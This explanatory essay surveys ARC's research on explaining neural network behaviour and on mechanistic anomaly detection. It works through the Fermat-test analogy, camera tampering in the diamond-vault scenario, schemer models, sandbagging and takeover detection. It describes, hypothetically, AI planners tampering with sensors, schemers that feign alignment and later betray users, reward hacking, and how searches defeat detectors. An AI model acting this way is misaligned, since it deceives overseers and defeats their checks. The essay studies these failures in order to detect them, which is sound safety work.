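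An untestable φ causes no more difficulty here than it did for the original estimator, because π can include the argument through φ and the budget need not cover testing φ.

ARC's claim about accuracy has also become stronger. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional compute than those of the best empirical method. Wu and colleagues point out that even if mechanistic methods can merely match every other method, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play.

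### Regularities that may have no explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack." The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network. Within the network, it is a brute fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training data.

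Once we accept some brute facts, we have to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves well in every test where it is instructed to. If an explanation may treat this as just another regularity in the data, we learn nothing from it about whether the model would behave well elsewhere. But we can also demand too much explanation. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that tried to derive one fact from the other would have to work out physics that the model never did, and it could run out of compute before it reached anything important. At the time, ARC hoped that a measure of explanation quality would direct the search to the right questions, but Matolcsi saw no workable plan for constructing such a measure.

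He also questions the principle within mathematics, where no data is involved. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. The presumption of independence even suggests that it is false. If pairs of rows behaved independently, the expected number of such tables of size 100 would be less than 1/2^8,000, yet they exist. Special constructions explain many individual sizes, but not why every size should have a table. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

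Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It had previously expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then be a brute fact too. ARC now thinks that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to derive that figure, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games with the same amount of computation.

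On this view, brute facts come only from data whose source is unknown. ARC's example is how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, which nobody can work out without measuring it. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because they haven't been optimized to look good to us, whereas training optimizes a model's parameters to look good to us. In a simple case, we might use samples to estimate the unknown mean of a normal distribution, then calculate the model's average output mechanistically from that estimate.

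Christiano relies on a preference for simple facts to keep "the model behaves well" from becoming a brute fact about the data. It takes very little information to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", but stating that a particular model always behaves well requires specifying the model, so that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. A search biased toward simple facts should therefore look for simpler ones from which the model's behavior follows. Christiano acknowledges that separating what we learn about the data from what we derive about the model still needs work, and ARC has not yet tested this part of the plan.

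His reply makes it clearer which facts should have an explanation. If ARC fails to explain a network whose task and inputs are fully specified, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity. The reply doesn't solve the Hadamard problem, which is purely mathematical and so should have an explanation.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable for neural networks. AlgZoo, ARC's collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, is a suitable test. Some of the networks have only a handful of parameters, and the tasks involve no facts about the outside world. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of these networks by its own standard.

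## What happens when inputs are selected because they pass

An explanation of a pass rate can be correct for random inputs but useless for inputs selected because they pass. Suppose 99.9% of the inputs on which f returns 1 have the property φ, and someone searches for a passing input that also meets a further requirement. If that requirement is more than 1,000 times as common among passing inputs without φ as among those with it, the search will usually find an input without φ.

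Suppose a billion inputs pass, of which 999 million have φ and one million don't. Suppose also that one in a million of the inputs with φ meets the requirement, as does one in a hundred of the inputs without φ. Then 999 inputs with φ meet the requirement, and so do 10,000 inputs without φ. Selecting for the requirement has raised the share of passing inputs without φ from 0.1% to about 91%.

In general, let ε be the share of passing inputs that lack φ, which is 1 − P(φ | f = 1). Let q₁ be the fraction of passing inputs with φ that meet the requirement, and let q₂ be the same fraction for passing inputs without φ. Among the selected inputs, the share without φ is

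εq₂ / (εq₂ + (1 − ε)q₁).

For a given ε, this depends only on the ratio of q₂ to q₁. The table shows the result when ε is 0.001.

| q₂ divided by q₁ | Share of selected inputs without φ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A requirement unrelated to φ leaves the share at 0.1%, so taking the first random input that passes is safe. The explanation of the pass rate remains correct in every row, and any sample of random inputs would be consistent with it.

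### A search that finds 1729

For the Fermat test, ε is tiny. For numbers up to 10^24, a requirement would have to be about 60 trillion times as common among Carmichael numbers as among primes before a search found both equally often. But it is easy to write down a requirement that does even more. Suppose someone looks for a passing number of the form

(6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1),

starting with k = 1. The first candidate is 7 × 13 × 19 = 1729. Subtracting 1 from each factor gives 6, 12 and 18, and all three divide 1,728, so 1729 is a Carmichael number. It passes whichever base the searcher picks, and the search ends there.

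No prime has this form, because each number is a product of three factors greater than 1. So q₁ is 0, and every number the search accepts is composite, however small ε is. Multiplying out the factors gives

1296k³ + 396k² + 36k + 1,

and someone who saw only this version might not notice that it never produces a prime. It also shows why the form is so good at fooling the test. Subtracting 1 leaves 36k(36k² + 11k + 1), which 6k, 12k and 18k all divide. Whenever the three factors are all prime, their product is therefore a Carmichael number. After k = 1, this next happens at k = 6, which gives 37 × 73 × 109 = 294,409.

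This is a danger only if the searcher cannot test for primality directly and the Fermat test is the best test available. The Miller–Rabin test with base 2, for example, shows that 1729 is composite. It computes the remainder 1,065, whose square is 656 × 1729 + 1. So 1,065 is a square root of 1 modulo 1729 other than 1 and −1, which could not exist if 1729 were prime.

### Actions that look good to the cameras

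Christiano's practical concern was a search of this kind over actions. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible action, and a planner looks for an action with a good predicted result. ARC compares the two searches step by step:

| Fermat test | Cameras |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass. | The model often predicts smiling human faces. |
| People explain this by the idea of a prime. | People explain this by the idea of a happy human. |
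| Carmichael numbers also pass. | The model also predicts smiling faces if an action would tamper with the cameras. |
| A search with an extra requirement finds Carmichael numbers. | A search for workable actions finds tampering. |

The extra requirement in the second column can simply be that the task is hard. If a robber is coming for the diamond in the vault, one plan in a trillion might stop the robber, while one in a billion might replace the camera feeds with old footage (these figures are invented). About 1,000 of every 1,001 plans that look good would then involve tampering. This holds even though the training data contained no tampering, and the diamond usually stayed in place there because nobody tried to take it.

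This can happen without any mistake by the model, which correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. The planner doesn't have to be a separate program, since training could produce a network that uses similar predictions to select actions internally. ARC also worries that improving the cameras each time someone finds a weakness could produce a system that works well for a long time and then fails abruptly and catastrophically.

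### Checking the reason as well as the result

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposed remedy. Researchers first collect situations where they are confident nobody tampered, and find an explanation of why the model so often predicts a diamond in them. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, they check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, they treat the prediction as suspect.

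ARC states the problem more generally for a function f with numerical outputs, a training set D and a new input x*. The problem is to determine how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D comes from the reasons that explain the variation within D. Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether x* looks unusual, but this problem concerns how the model processes x*, so an input can look ordinary and still be anomalous, or the reverse.

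Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer holds. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms, but now it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. ARC thinks even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly. Normally the diamond stays the same because small disturbances don't alter it, and a swap is a very large disturbance.

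Explanations of real models will have many parts, so ARC needs a rule for deciding which parts are normal. It uses the "plausibly good" sets of reasons mentioned earlier. Each set explains all but a small share of the behavior in training, because that share may have bad reasons behind it. If any of these sets fails to explain the new case, researchers treat the case as suspect.

For example, suppose four reasons account for 60%, 39%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the cases in training, and the allowance for bad reasons is 1%. A set of reasons can leave out the third, the fourth, or both, but not the first or second. A new case that arises from the third reason therefore raises an alarm, even if that reason is harmless. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because a smaller allowance removes them. With an allowance of 0.5%, only the fourth reason would raise an alarm.

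The rule would treat Carmichael numbers as suspect in the Fermat test, because they account for far fewer passes than any reasonable allowance. But applying the rule to 1729 requires a discriminator to determine which reason made 1729 pass. Any working version of mechanistic anomaly detection would be an efficient discriminator, so if no efficient discriminator exists, no version can work.

ARC suggested several small test problems in which a discriminator should exist. One uses a Game of Life grid with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider traveled between them. An agent that can insert gliders at the edge of the grid could get the same readings by sending two gliders, one to each sensor. The discriminator has to tell the two cases apart so that a planner can choose actions that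 send one glider along the diagonal.

### Other methods that need a discriminator

Christiano argued that if distinct mechanisms are sometimes impossible to tell apart, the problem would extend well beyond anomaly detection. He expected that every alignment approach that keeps working for arbitrarily capable systems would then need some further fact about tampering or about how good decisions are made.

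One approach is to train a model to answer questions honestly, including whether someone has tampered with the cameras. Researchers try to design a loss function, the score that training minimizes, so that honest answers score lowest. ARC points out that this can't help if no efficient procedure gives the honest answer. For example, no loss function can make training find an efficient primality test if none exists.

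Interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, has the same limitation. It can help when a discriminator exists but nobody has a loss function that would lead training to it. If no discriminator exists, understanding the network won't let anyone efficiently tell which predictions rest on tampering. This argument applies only if there is no discriminator at all, including ones nobody has discovered yet. For example, a researcher who understood the Fermat test well enough to invent Miller–Rabin would have found a discriminator.

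In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and in amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants. Both try to replace opaque predictions with reasoning that people can follow. But if the best predictions come from a learned model whose predictions nobody can check for tampering, a system limited to such reasoning will perform worse. Christiano thought this might make the system uncompetitive rather than dangerous. He also thought a large enough disadvantage could still be catastrophic, because without coordination others would use the more capable system.

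He was more hopeful about recursive reward modeling, in which people evaluate each new AI system with help from earlier ones. It could work if the people and their assistants can protect the sensors, even against an attacker that predicts better than they do. He also thought the problem might not appear soon, and that even in fairly pessimistic cases people might manage it for a long time, possibly with systems well beyond human ability.

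The argument shows what would follow if discriminators for tampering didn't exist. The Fermat test is weak evidence that they don't, since several discriminators exist for primality. When a reader asked whether getting honest answers from a model requires telling mechanisms apart, Christiano replied that ARC's approach at the time did, but other approaches might not.

### Three fallbacks

Christiano proposed three ways to deal with tampering if distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart.

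The first option is to make tampering harder than the task itself, which means reducing q₂ until honest solutions are easier to find. People could install many redundant sensors and hire others to attack the sensors. They would only need to judge, by a very cautious standard, whether a particular record of actions and observations might be the result of tampering, rather than build a sensor that detects every takeover. Overseers could also watch for actions that create another agent to do the tampering. One reader suggested putting a tag with a cryptographic secret inside the diamond and checking it continuously through the camera, so that a thief would have to extract the secret between two frames.

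Christiano had two reservations. A sensor reading may just be whatever ends up in a file in a data center, and anyone who controlled the data center could rewrite it. He also disliked relying only on the defenders' physical advantage to prevent tampering when the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could.

The second fallback is to protect the sensors well enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, and then to look for signs of deliberate tampering in whatever proposes the actions. Even if the predictor can't distinguish tampering from success, the proposer might. For example, someone who finds 1729 by searching numbers of the form (6k + 1)(12k + 1)(18k + 1) already has its factors, so they can tell it is composite without any primality test.

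A random search could still find a Carmichael number without knowing its factors, but such numbers are so rare that this hardly ever happens. Christiano noted that the primality example doesn't fit easily into this second setting, which suggests that finding a proposer with no discriminator may be a different and harder problem. But he had no argument that a proposer must always be able to tell the difference. Building another agent and having it tamper is also a simple action that is always available. Since that agent would have to tamper deliberately, he thought the approach might cover this case if it worked at all.

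The third fallback starts from how odd it would be for human faces to stand in the same relation to camera images as primes do to the Fermat test. The model's grasp of "human face" would then be extremely weak, and one could reasonably say that it doesn't know whether anyone is in the room. Researchers could try to define "knowing" formally, design methods that catch any tampering a model knows about, and verify that the model understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply. One way to verify this would be to monitor how hard it is to train the model to answer questions about what is happening, and treat any increase in difficulty as a warning. Christiano called this fallback a vague catch-all, and the definition of knowledge it needs doesn't exist.

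### Is this a failure of capability?

A reader of the post objected that the Fermat test illustrates a gap in capability and has little to do with alignment. The reader gave the example of "etheric interference," a way of tampering with sensors that leaves no trace in the training data, so no model could learn about it. Similarly, a model trained without any Carmichael numbers will fail on them. The usual remedy for such a gap is to catch an example and train on it. And if the AI itself is supposed to be doing the tampering, it can hardly use a method it has learned nothing about.

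Christiano replied that he wasn't worried about etheric interference either, because a model that can't predict a method's effects will never recommend it. In his example, the model predicts that Carmichael numbers pass because it runs the Fermat test on every candidate. It can therefore generate numbers until one looks prime, and a planner can likewise generate actions until one looks good. He was concerned only with tampering whose success the model predicts using reasoning it learned in training.

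The reader accepted this but doubted that such a model could exist. An ordinary physics simulation traces events from cause to effect, so good enough interpretability tools should reveal whether someone touched the cameras. Those tools would fail only if the model were a much stranger collection of rules of thumb, and perhaps someone could prove that no sufficiently capable model is like that. Christiano also found the situation bizarre and hoped either to rule it out or to learn how to recognize it.

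His reply seems to answer the objection. Training on examples of tampering works if someone notices them, but successful tampering produces the readings people hoped to see. Whether the resulting failure is one of capability or alignment depends on what it means for a model to know something. Christiano declined to settle that by defining the term. He argued that "knowledge" is still so vague that excusing a disaster because the AI didn't know it was causing one makes it too easy to ignore the problem.

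### When a slow model defines the property

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can define tampering precisely. ARC therefore often studies an easier case, which Matolcsi describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A trusted model, T, reasons at great length before it answers. Researchers train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster, but U may be deceptively aligned, or a "schemer." The task is to detect, in about the time it takes to run U, when U's answer differs from the one T would give.

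Here the property has an exact definition: U gives the same answer as T. Running T would test this, but T is too slow for routine use. Occasional checks would measure how often the two models disagree. But if U gave a bad answer on one input in a million, 10,000 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding no bad answers, and even an accurate disagreement rate wouldn't identify which answers were bad.

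A fast test might be possible. U learned to solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere in U's computation. Matolcsi was puzzled about how to use T to find it. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U to parts of T that play the same role, and read the honest answer from the matching parts of U.

Matolcsi tests this idea on chess. Let T be the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by considering every continuation to the end of the game, and let U be a strong chess-playing network. T and U will often choose the same move, but minimax takes exponential time and considers vast numbers of positions that U never represents. Matolcsi could not imagine how anyone would match U's neural activations to steps of the minimax algorithm, or use that match to detect that U had deliberately played badly.

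He was almost as pessimistic about realistic cases. If U answers in a single pass and T writes out a long chain of reasoning, the two may have no corresponding steps. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about websites and people. He concluded that having T makes the question clearer but may not make it much easier to answer.

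In the discussion beneath *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes another way to catch a chess program that stops trying, which doesn't require a match against a slower player. An estimator would output the program's probability of winning from the current position, not whether the program is trying. But a good explanation of the program has to include whatever normally makes it win, so the estimate should fall in games where that part of the computation is missing.

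Christiano applies the same idea to an AI takeover. The estimator would give the probability that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it, and that probability should rise sharply when the model starts to act against them. Because this method predicts what people would later observe instead of explaining why an output occurred, it fails if the model can deceive the investigators too. He acknowledges that researchers would then have to find a way to refer to the causes of observations, which is the original difficulty.

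### False alarms

Christiano noticed in 2022 that even a perfect method for telling reasons apart could flag good behavior. If no training example includes an attempted theft, the diamond always stays in place because nobody disturbed it. When a robber does appear and the AI stops the theft, the diamond stays in place for a new reason, and a detector could flag this just as it would flag tampering.

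ARC suggested that a second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. Whether nobody came or the AI stopped a thief, the diamond's presence explains both the picture and the weight. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. Researchers could look for the last point that the two readings' histories share, and accept any new cause that acts through that point. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

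Matolcsi thought false alarms were a more serious problem than his colleagues did. In his example, no training case involves nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but he doubted that any rule would count this as the usual reason while still counting tampering as unusual. He suspected that even a robber with a slightly different drill might set off an alarm, while his colleagues expected alarms only in stranger cases. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

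ARC's later proposal uses the fact that half-finished tampering tends to make the cameras disagree. If we delete half of the actions in a plan to fake the feeds, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it has gone. Deleting half of an honest plan may let the robber succeed, but every camera will then show an empty vault. A plan is suspect if some subset of its actions would make the cameras contradict each other.

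Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several problems. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, although he expects a cleverer search could avoid trying them all. If the AI hires people to tamper, deleting the order to hire them removes all the tampering at once, so no contradiction appears. If the robber attacks the cameras, an honest AI that defends them all will look as if it tampered with them, because carrying out only half of its defense would leave some cameras working and others faked. ARC had no solution to this last case.

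Making the detector more tolerant may cause it to miss a schemer turning on its users. A schemer behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later, and it may betray its users for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover a battle between nanobots, it may also cover this betrayal. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a member of ARC agreed that false alarms were among the biggest objections, and added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome them.

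### The position in 2026

Some researchers have tested anomaly detectors without first having a theory of explanation. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the outcome didn't occur. The detector has to find these cases using trusted examples that contain no tampering. They saw considerable room for improvement in both the detection methods and the datasets.

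Two years later, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector on the internal features of language models. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. think the methods could be useful when little is at stake. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the main thing missing is a reliable way to divide a network into individual mechanisms.

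*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares inputs without first identifying the mechanisms. It uses influence functions, which measure how much a model's results on two inputs depend on the same parameters. A new input is suspect if its result doesn't depend on the parameters in the same way as results on trusted inputs.

Detection rates from such tests apply only to anomalies like the ones tested. If a planner searches until it finds an action that looks good and raises no alarm, the detector is in effect part of f. The relevant ε is then the share of accepted actions that fool both the cameras and the detector. It may be much smaller than before, but the formula for selected inputs still applies.

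Anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The researcher can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to understand why models perform well. If anomaly detection succeeded, the researcher thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

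Christiano favors the same order of work because a detector of this kind needs an explanation to compare new cases with. He still believes that explanations will make it possible to define loss functions in terms of the causes of what people observe. But in *Returning to ARC* he writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck. ARC is starting with computations, where the thing to be explained has an exact definition, and plans to move on to observable events. The hardest step is referring to something like the diamond itself as the cause of a pattern in the readings. Christiano has some ideas about why that should be possible, but says they are far from a complete story.
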